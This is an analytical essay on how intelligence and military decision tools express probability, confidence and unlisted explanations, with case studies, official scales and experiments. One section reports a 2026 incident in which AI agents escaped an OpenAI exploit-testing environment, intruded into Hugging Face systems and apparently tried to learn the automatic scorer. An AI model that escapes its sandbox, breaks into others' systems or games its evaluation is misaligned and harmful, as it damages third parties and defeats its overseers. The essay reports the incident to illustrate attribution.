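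*Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgement depends on knowledge of this case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand. In principle, the analyst can measure it by recalculating the estimate from a neutral starting point and seeing how far it moves. If she starts at 10% and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate rises to 25%, whereas starting from 50% would give 75%. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the results would be 99.1% and 99.9%, and the starting point would hardly matter. A minister who sees the 25% and the 75% side by side knows to ask where the 10% came from. The gap does not make the 25% wrong. A doctor who tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, simply because it is rare, is probably right even though the doctor has no evidence about this patient.

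*Range of reasonable opinion* is the spread of probabilities that competent people could defend from the same evidence. The range can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists, for example, run detailed simulations, but different models give substantially different results. Conversely, someone with a fixed belief may have no doubt about the answer despite having no evidence about the case. When the range is wide, the minister knows to ask her advisers to explain the disagreement.

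*Responsiveness to new information* is how far the estimate is likely to move if analysts keep working, which depends on the time and resources available. Suppose a contact has a 25% chance of being hostile, and a patrol aircraft will be close enough to identify it in four minutes. The tool might give a one in four chance that the estimate will then be about 90%, and a three in four chance that it will be about 3%. Weighted by their chances, these must average to the current 25%, because an officer who expects his estimate to rise on average should raise it now. The same arithmetic limits the chance that a very high estimate will fall sharply. An analyst whose estimate is 95% can expect at most a one in ten chance of learning something that lowers it to 50% or less.

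A judgement can score badly on the first two parts and well on the third, responsiveness. Any figure for the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, but another month of study would probably not change it. Responsiveness is the most useful of the three for a captain with minutes to decide, because it indicates whether information that arrives in that time is likely to change the estimate.

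### Al-Kibar, 2007

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the White House that Syria had almost finished a secret nuclear reactor in its eastern desert, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor*. American analysts had followed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists for years. They had also seen satellite images of the building, near al-Kibar on the Euphrates, but could not tell what it was for.

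That spring they obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside it during construction. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of a press briefing, describes how they matched windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. The photographs showed a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium.

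Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor, and high confidence that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built this reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

Yet Hayden did not doubt the last claim. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), he writes that he told the president the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because he and his colleagues could think of no other use for it. It had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. He rated his confidence as low because analysts had not found a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, or any work on a warhead.

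Bush decided against a strike. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify one unless US intelligence agencies "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September, and Syria did not retaliate.

When American officials explained this to reporters in April 2008, the word "low" confused people. One official said that the rating meant "not more or less sure" and only marked which claims had a large body of evidence behind them. The same day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Cloak and stagger* called the low-confidence finding "bizarre". An ordinary reader would take "low confidence" to mean "improbable",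 and on that reading the finding would be bizarre. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) warns that decision-makers may similarly misunderstand how the two ratings relate.

The arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis raised a better objection in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He asks why anyone found it reassuring that the agencies had not found a plutonium plant, since they might not have known where it was. As with the silent radars in Petrov's case, finding nothing is strong evidence that there was no plant only if the search would probably have found one. Bush could not tell from the phrase "low confidence" whether it would have.

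It also did not tell him how long he could safely wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so taking time for further study would do little harm. But the officials at the briefing said that by August 2007 it could have started up at any time, although they expected weeks or months of testing first. Lewis points out that the time to strike a reactor is before it starts running, since bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material. He may therefore have had months rather than years in which further study would be useful.

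Bob Woodward of the Washington Post reported that Hayden had worded his findings to discourage a strike, but Hayden denied it. Written criteria for "low" confidence would have made it easier to tell who was right.

### Abbottabad, 2011

American intelligence officers found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man they believed had once been Osama bin Laden's courier. The man had said on the telephone that he was "with the same people as before". Much of the evidence was also consistent with the compound's occupant being another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

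In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden lived in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects the published accounts of their answers. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people were near 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

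Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have settled on a higher figure. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, he should act on a probability of 60%, and if 80% is twice as credible as 40%, he should act on 67%. Averaging 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%. They would discount the lowest estimates further, because these came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence, as Obama's probably had. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but if the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84% for someone who knows both. A tool that averages the conclusions of separate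 sensors or teams can therefore badly understate a danger.

When Obama asked why his advisers disagreed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas his own work on the pre-war Iraq intelligence had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama then knew that the disagreement came from his advisers' past experience and that nobody was holding back a decisive fact.

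Responsiveness had the most effect on the timing of the raid. When Obama first heard of the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more ways of finding out who lived there. By spring the agencies had tried everything feasible without identifying the occupants, who might notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change decided when to act. American forces raided the compound on 2 May and killed bin Laden.

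Bin Laden's presence does not prove that the officer who said 95% was a better judge than Morell, who said 60%. It favours the officer's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (95 to 60). The United States did not attack al-Kibar, even though, on Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading, analysts had better evidence, disagreed less and were surer about it than about bin Laden.

### Whether people can tell the parts apart

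For their first experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington, with a response rate of 88%. About a third were civilians, and 12% were officers from other countries. Each participant read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and limits on air travel after a reported plot. The experimenters randomly varied the probability in each case by 15 percentage points, so the chance that the hostages were in the building was either 60% or 75%. They also varied whether analysts had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further study could substantially change the analysts' view. Participants rated four statements about each proposal on a seven-point scale.

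Probability and all three parts of confidence each had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. The effect of reliability on the central question, whether to approve the action, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had twice as large an effect on willingness to delay as on any other rating, as the researchers had predicted. Disagreement among analysts also mattered most for delay, although they had expected it to matter most for ethics and politics.

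When analysts agreed and did not expect their view to change, average support for gathering more information was 4.31. Disagreement raised this to 5.01, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. When analysts said their view could change, support was 5.19 and disagreement added only 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have considered first whether they would learn anything by waiting, and if not, they still hesitated when the analysts disagreed.

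The second experiment tested whether people can produce such ratings, not just read them. A thousand members of the public, recruited online, each answered ten questions about political events in 2016. For each one, they gave a probability, then rated on five-point scales how much reliable information they had, whether reasonable people could disagree and whether more study could change their answer. The three ratings were identical only 17% of the time, and a quarter of the time they differed by at least three points. Correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

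The differences also followed a pattern across questions. People said they had unusually little information about whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured. They thought Obama's approval rating was unusually open to disagreement, and that more study was unlikely to change their view on whether Congress would pass gun control. About 65% of these differences between questions were statistically significant after controlling for the other ratings.

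So people without training can tell the three ideas apart, which is encouraging for display designers. But nobody checked whether the answers that people called stable were more stable. The participants also read short paragraphs without a deadline, and an officer with a minute left may not take in a probability and three ratings.

### The rules in the United States and Britain

American intelligence agencies must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015, since amended), which sets seven bands of likelihood. Britain's government analysts use a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick.

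| United States | Range | Britain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

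The American directive also allows a second set of words, such as "remote" and "probable", but strongly discourages mixing the two sets. It tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, how far a judgement depends on assumptions, and which future observations would change it. Under the directive, confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

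British analysts also rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It said it had high confidence in all its assessments except the government's precise motive for an attack of that size at that time. Readers could tell that the committee had firmer grounds for its judgment about responsibility than for its judgment about motive.

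The American rule about separate sentences began as guidance in 2013, after senior readers complained that they could not follow the assessments. A bad sentence of the old kind would be "We assess with moderate confidence that State X will probably attack this week." The reader cannot tell whether "moderate" lowers the probability, repeats it or describes the sources. A repaired version might read:

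> State X will probably attack within seven days (about 60%). We have moderate confidence in this estimate, which depends mainly on two intercepted orders from a source that has been right before. Our analysts' individual estimates range from 45% to 70%. A satellite will pass over the bridging units' depot at 06:00 tomorrow. If the units have left, we would raise the estimate to about 85%, and if they have not, we would lower it to about 40%.

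Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences does little good if the reasons are missing. An internal National Intelligence University paper (2024), written about five years before its release, found that the new rule had not ended the confusion and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. It also called it nonsensical to say that one country "almost certainly will invade" another tomorrow and then add "We have low confidence in this judgment".

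The paper's claim is right for that example, because invasions are rare and it takes strong evidence to raise a small base rate above 95%. But it would be wrong as a general rule. Hayden needed little evidence about Syria's warheads to be nearly sure about al-Kibar, because he knew what such reactors are for.

Software can also confuse probability with confidence. A writer for The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, using a scale he had proposed, and got the answer "Possible (30–50%)". The range is only the width of that band on the scale, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how far experts disagree. A tool could rerun its calculation from a neutral starting point to test how much its assumptions matter, and list the next observations that could change the figure. Asking the same language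 model five times would be a poor way to measure disagreement, since all five answers come from the same training.

### Should confidence affect the decision?

Many decision theorists think only the probability should matter. Their argument starts from an experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds red and black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. They are acting as if the second urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red and also less than a 50% chance of giving black, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. On this view, a commander who treats a well-founded 60% differently from a vague 60% is making the same mistake.

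The argument does show that a tool should never lower a probability to express doubt about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that caution can raise or lower an estimate. A cautious analyst understates the chance that a raid will find its target and overstates the chance that an enemy will attack. The reader cannot correct for this without knowing which mistake the analyst was trying to avoid.

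But the urn example leaves out the option of waiting. If a gambler could look inside the second urn before betting, he should rationally prefer that urn, because he could then bet on the more common colour. A captain facing the 25% contact can often do something similar by holding fire until the patrol aircraft arrives, if the danger of waiting four minutes is small enough. This reply is consistent with everything the theorists say about expected losses, so they have no reason to reject it. In their 2013 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that the option of waiting was the main reason to report confidence, and that describing the quality of the evidence should have little influence on the decision.

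By 2018 they gave more weight to a moral reason. Many people believe that a government should not harm others without concrete evidence about the case, no matter how likely its suspicion is to be right. Courts keep hearsay from juries partly for this reason, and Bush's answer to Olmert appealed to a similar one.

Suppose 95% of the boats that leave a certain harbour at night are on their way to attack a warship. The warship's captain sees another boat leave and knows nothing else about it. On a different night, his crew watch men load what looks like a rocket launcher onto a boat, and the chance of an attack is again 95%. Sinking either boat carries the same risk of killing innocent people, yet sinking the first seems worse. A fisherman can avoid the second kind of suspicion by not carrying anything that looks like a launcher, but he can't control what other boats from his harbour have done.

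This is a good reason for a government with months to decide to demand evidence about the particular case before it strikes first, but a weaker one for a captain with a boat forty seconds from his ship. His sailors have done nothing to deserve harm either, and they bear the risk if he waits for better evidence. A tool can help him by showing whether its 95% comes from evidence about this boat or from the harbour's record, but that does not settle how much the difference should count.

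## Ignorance: when the right explanation may not be on the list

The captain watching boats leave the harbour did not know whether they were attacking or fishing, but he assumed it was one or the other. If the boats were full of refugees, or adrift with nobody aboard, both explanations were wrong, and more evidence about rocket launchers would only shift probability between them.

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses that somebody has entered, so the result does not show whether the right one is missing. Even when the evidence fits all of them poorly, the one that fits least badly can receive most of the probability.

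### Why an unfamiliar contact gets a confident label

Many classifiers are neural networks that give a contact a raw score for each class they know, then convert the scores to percentages with a step called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the percentages always add up to 100%. Suppose a network knows only fighters, airliners and helicopters, and the radar picks up a large drone unlike anything in its training data. If the raw scores are 4 for fighter, 1 for airliner and 0 for helicopter, the screen shows "fighter, 94%".

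Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would also give 94%, because softmax uses only the gaps between scores. If low scores mean that the contact looks little like any known class, softmax discards that information. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, add that the calculation does not ensure that the percentages match how often the labels are right. An operator could easily take "94% fighter" to mean that the contact is very probably a fighter, when it shows only that "fighter" scored higher than the other two classes.

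### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its internal systems and carried out the campaign from start to finish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it work out in hours what the intruder had done.

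The company knew much less about who was responsible. It wrote that it did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It noted that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Both guesses assumed that somebody had meant to attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with their usual refusals reduced. The agents had escaped the test environment, which OpenAI had not intended. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, but an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

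OpenAI's technical report, published in August, explains how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour by agents in its test environment. At first it saw no link to the intrusion. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its clean-up. It told OpenAI that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

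The matching credentials alone were fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But it is very unlikely that an unrelated intruder would also have left traces of the same OpenAI server and storage account.

The agents' purpose is less settled. OpenAI's July statement described them as trying to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face later called the intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation, in a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents had taken part, and concluded that the agents attacked mainly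 to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

METR's explanation is probably the best available, because its team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But the team relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to review them, and it did not check how OpenAI had traced the intrusion, so that part depends on what the two companies said.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Someone who correctly identified the agents as OpenAI's would therefore have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI had ordered an attack.

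Hugging Face did well to admit what it did not know. A defence ministry in the same position during a stand-off might have used software that divided 100% of the probability among known state groups and criminal gangs, and would have attributed the attack to one of them. The July 2026 incident involved a test that got out, and missile warning offered a precedent from November 1979, when test data entered NORAD's live system. Any list of explanations for an attack should always include the possibility that nobody intended it.

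### Leaving room for something else

A catch-all hypothesis is an entry for "something we have not listed". To use one, a designer needs a starting probability for it and an estimate of how likely each observation would be if it were true.

A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives a rough first estimate of the chance that the right explanation is not on the list. Suppose a radar station has explained 200 puzzling contacts, and ten of the explanations have come up exactly once. The chance that the next contact has an explanation the station has never seen is then about 10 in 200, or 5%. The rule works because explanations that have come up only once show how often new ones are still appearing. It assumes that future contacts will come from the same mixture as past ones, and an inventive adversary will try to make that assumption false.

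Nobody knows what an unlisted object would look like, so the designer has to treat almost any odd observation as fairly likely to come from one. In the invented example below, a contact slows to a speed at which most aircraft would stall.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of flying this slowly | After, with a catch-all | After, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70% | 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
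| Friendly military | 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Hostile aircraft | 5% | 6% | 22% | 77% |
| Something unlisted | 5% | 20% | 72% | not available |

Without the catch-all, the tool reports a 77% chance that the contact is hostile, mainly because the other two explanations fit even worse. With it, the figure is 22%. This result depends heavily on the 20% in the last row, which is a guess. If the designer had guessed 2%, the figure would be 61%. The tool should let its user change that guess and see the effect.

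People also tend to neglect what a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Having the software propose a probability for explanations not on the list is therefore safer than leaving a box for a busy analyst to fill in.

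### When the tool declines to answer

A tool abstains when it leaves a contact unclassified because the evidence is too weak or too unfamiliar. To detect unfamiliar contacts, the tool measures how far each new one lies from its training examples in features such as speed, size and radar return. Engineers set a cut-off by running known contacts through the tool and choosing a distance that, for example, 99% of them fall within. When a new contact lies beyond the cut-off, the tool shows the contact's measurements without a label.

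The engineers know that the cut-off will leave one familiar contact in a hundred unlabelled. They cannot calculate how many unfamiliar contacts will fall within it, because that would require a sample of things nobody has thought of. A decoy built to resemble an airliner will easily fall within it. The tool should also give its reason for abstaining, because the track label "unknown" covers both ambiguous and unfamiliar contacts. An officer who reads "fighter and airliner about equally likely" knows to look for evidence that separates the two, whereas one who reads "resembles nothing in the records" knows to consider a third possibility.

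Engineers often assume that when a tool abstains, people decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. One group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

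| On conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that an abstaining AI might or might not have predicted the condition, yet many seem to have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The AI still showed its predictions for the other conditions, which may also have drawn attention to those instead. Compared with working without AI, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments, while the rest missed 13 points more. But the clinicians with that experience were also older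 and more often physicians, so the experience may not explain the difference.

This was a favourable test, because the experimenters knew the right answers and had the AI withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system would fail to withhold some wrong predictions. If a warship's crew reacted as the clinicians did, they would overlook more attacks when the tool abstained than if they had no tool.

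A frightened crew might err the other way. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to show more small, slow objects. Within days, American fighters shot down three objects even though officials openly said they could not identify them. President Joe Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

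### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a 90% guarantee, the standard method that Hullman and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Collect past contacts whose identity is now known and which the software did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, subtract the probability the software gave to the true label from 1. A high score means that the truth would have surprised the software.
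3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new contact, list every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every label to which the software gives at least 15%.

If the software gives a new contact 55% for hostile, 35% for neutral and 10% for friend, the tool displays "hostile or neutral". The guarantee assumes only that the new contact is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that they were equally likely to turn up in any order. The new contact's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the software is poor, although the lists will then be longer.

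But the 90% guarantee is an average over all contacts. Suppose 980 of every 1,000 contacts are airliners and 20 are hostile. A tool's sets could include the right label for 92% of the airliners and omit "hostile" for all 20 hostile aircraft. The sets would still include the right label for 90.2% of contacts, which meets the guarantee.

Engineers can fix this by calibrating on hostile contacts separately, but a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past examples of them. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including "hostile" in every set, which makes the label useless. The sets are also drawn from a fixed list of labels, so they can't account for an explanation missing from that list.

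The guarantee weakens further when the adversary changes its behaviour. If its aircraft start flying airline routes and sending civil transponder replies, the software may give "hostile" a probability of only 5% for each of them, and the 15% cut-off will exclude "hostile" from the list every time. The old contacts are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, so the 90% figure applies only to the adversary's earlier behaviour. Some methods adjust the cut-off after each mistake. They suit a firm that can check its sales forecasts every evening better than a ship that may not survive its first mistake.

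The user's reactions can cause a similar problem. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) studies people and software that revise a set of answers together over several rounds. The software should keep a right answer the person has proposed and add one the person has missed. Because people change their proposals after seeing the software's, calibration done beforehand no longer holds. An adversary who watches a ship respond to its tool's warnings could also upset the calibration by changing its behavior, and would have more reason than the user to do so.

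Experiments have produced mixed results on whether these sets help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people worked on three classification tasks. Those who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw fixed-length lists, although both contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length showed how unsure the model was.

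In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images, choosing from 1,000 categories. The researchers made some images unfamiliar to the model by adding blur, frost or snow. When these unfamiliar images were easy, people who saw a prediction set (a list of possible labels) were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for those who saw only the model's top guess. When they were hard, the results depended on the length of the set.

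| Help shown on hard, distorted images | Shorter sets (about 30 labels) | Longer sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% correct | 52% correct |
| Model's top guess | 17% | 41% |
| Model's top ten guesses | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

The sets contained the right answer for nine in ten of these images, but people picked it only about half the time. With the longer sets, they did no better than people with no help. A warning tool would usually have a handful of labels rather than 1,000, so its sets would be easier to search. But in this experiment the right label was always among the 1,000 categories, even when snow obscured the picture. The results therefore show how people identify familiar things in distorted pictures, and a new kind of contact may be harder to identify.

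### Belief functions

A tool that uses probability theory must divide 100% among single explanations, even when the evidence does not distinguish between them. In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed an alternative in which evidence can support a group of explanations without favouring any one of them.

Suppose a ship's receiver picks up a signal from an approaching contact, which must be hostile, neutral or friendly. There is a 30% chance that the receiver is fully working, in which case the signal proves that the contact is hostile. There is a 40% chance that a fault has made the receiver less precise, in which case the signal shows only that the contact is not friendly. There is a 30% chance that the receiver is broken, in which case the signal provides no information about the contact. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns a mass of 0.3 to "hostile", 0.4 to "hostile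 or neutral" and 0.3 to "hostile, neutral or friendly".

*Belief* in an explanation is the total mass that supports it and nothing else. *Plausibility* is the total mass compatible with it. For "hostile", belief is 0.3 and plausibility is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 1.0. A plausibility of 1.0 means that no evidence counts against the explanation, but a hurried officer could mistake it for certainty.

| Explanation | Belief | Plausibility | After an even split |
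|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.3 | 1.0 | 60% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Friend | 0 | 0.3 | 10% |

The tool produces the single percentages in the last column by dividing each undecided mass equally among the explanations it covers. "Hostile" keeps its 0.3 and gains half of 0.4 and a third of the other 0.3, which makes 0.6. Only half of that 60% comes from evidence that the contact is hostile, and the rest comes from the equal split, which depends on how the designer drew up the list. If someone replaces "neutral" with "neutral airliner" and "neutral warplane", the figure for "hostile" falls to 51%, although nobody has learned anything new about the contact.

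Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule for combining two independent sources can make an explanation certain even when both sources gave it little mass. The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the explanations that both allow. If there are none, it discards the product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they sum to 1. Suppose a radar puts 0.99 on "fighter" and 0.01 on "balloon", while a camera puts 0.99 on "airliner" and 0.01 on "balloon". The only explanation that both allow is "balloon", with a product of 0.0001. The rule scales this up to 1, so the tool reports that the object is certainly a balloon.

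Defenders of the rule reply that Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same figures, because each sensor completely rules out the explanation the other rates most likely. They are right, and the main fault is letting a sensor rule anything out completely. Allowing a 10% chance that each sensor is broken gives much more sensible combined masses of 0.47 for "fighter", 0.47 for "airliner", 0.01 for "balloon" and 0.05 undecided.

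The discarded products are still worth showing. In Zadeh's case they add up to 0.9999, and still to 0.81 after the allowance for broken sensors. Philippe Smets, who developed a later version of the theory, proposed keeping this total as a sign that the truth may not be on the list. A conflict that large could also mean that a sensor is faulty, or that the two sensors are tracking different aircraft, as may have happened on the Vincennes. An officer would want to know about any of these problems before relying on the combined result.

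### Turning a range into a number

For the signal in the example, the evidence leaves the probability of a hostile contact anywhere from 30% to 100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser claim that an analyst can always condense such a range to a single point. Their case is strong when a decision cannot wait. A captain who fires has treated the contact as likely enough to be hostile to justify firing, even if he never put a number on it. If the tool gives him only a range, he has to condense it himself under pressure.

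The difficulty is choosing which point in the range to use. Suppose that 90% of aircraft in the area are neutral, 8% are friendly and 2% are hostile. If the tool divides the undecided mass in those proportions, the probability that the contact is hostile is about 31%, compared with 60% for the even split. The 31% is a better estimate because it uses what the crew knows about aircraft in the area. Friedman and Zeckhauser are right that a tool can condense the range to a single number, but that number depends on a base rate as well as on the signal. They had more information when they averaged advisers' estimates, because each adviser had already settled on a number. The receiver's signal gives no reason to favour one end of the range over the other.

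Some people worry that readers who see a range will act on its worst end. Hullman and colleagues cite a finding that prediction sets are ideal for decision-makers who want to make the worst possible outcome as good as they can. Such a person may treat "hostile or neutral" much like "hostile". According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. If the governments on both sides of a crisis reason like that, each will prepare for an attack even if the other hasn't planned one.

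Which end of the range a reader treats as the worst case depends on the mistake he fears. A captain who remembers the Stark will act on the 100% because he fears holding fire against an attacker, while one who remembers Iran Air 655 will act on the 30% because he fears killing passengers. Both will think they are being cautious. Showing only "60%" would not solve this, because it would hide how little evidence there is. It would be better to show the 31% as the main figure, along with the base rate it relies on, and to put the range underneath with a note that checking the receiver could narrow it.

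## How wording and display change what people do

On the official American and British scales, a contact with a 31% chance of being hostile is "unlikely" to be hostile. A captain who reads that word may turn his attention elsewhere, though nearly one in three such contacts would be hostile. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official whose office wrote the agency's main forecasts, described the same problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He wrote that a 30% chance of something important was "highly significant", but that an analyst who called it "improbable" would probably sound more negative than he meant to.

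### Kent's odds and what readers made of them

In March 1951 Kent's office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. The board members who had approved the sentence hadn't noticed that they disagreed about the odds too. When Kent asked them, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

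As a remedy, Kent assigned a numerical probability to each of five phrases. He had first picked eleven phrases and looked for numbers to fit them, but intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. He reserved "possible", without a modifier, for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. He conceded that many readers were poets too, and might misunderstand even a careful writer.

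In the same year, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The percentages in brackets below are the share of each group whose figure was within ten points of that group's most common answer.

| Phrase | Kent's figure | Analysts' commonest answer | Policy officers' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93% | 90% (99% agreed) | 90% (94%) |
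| Probably | 75% | 75% (90%) | 70% (86%) |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% (85%) | 20% (76%) |
| Possibly | none | 50% (53%) | 50% (51%) |
| Serious possibility | banned | 60% (49%) | 70% (55%) |

This test of agreement is lenient, since two people who took "probably" to mean 65% and 85% would both pass, but "serious possibility" still failed it. The "probably not" row supports Kent's worry, because he meant 30% and his readers mostly took it to mean 20%. Real disagreement was probably wider, since people who thought such words could have no numerical meaning may have thrown the questionnaire away.

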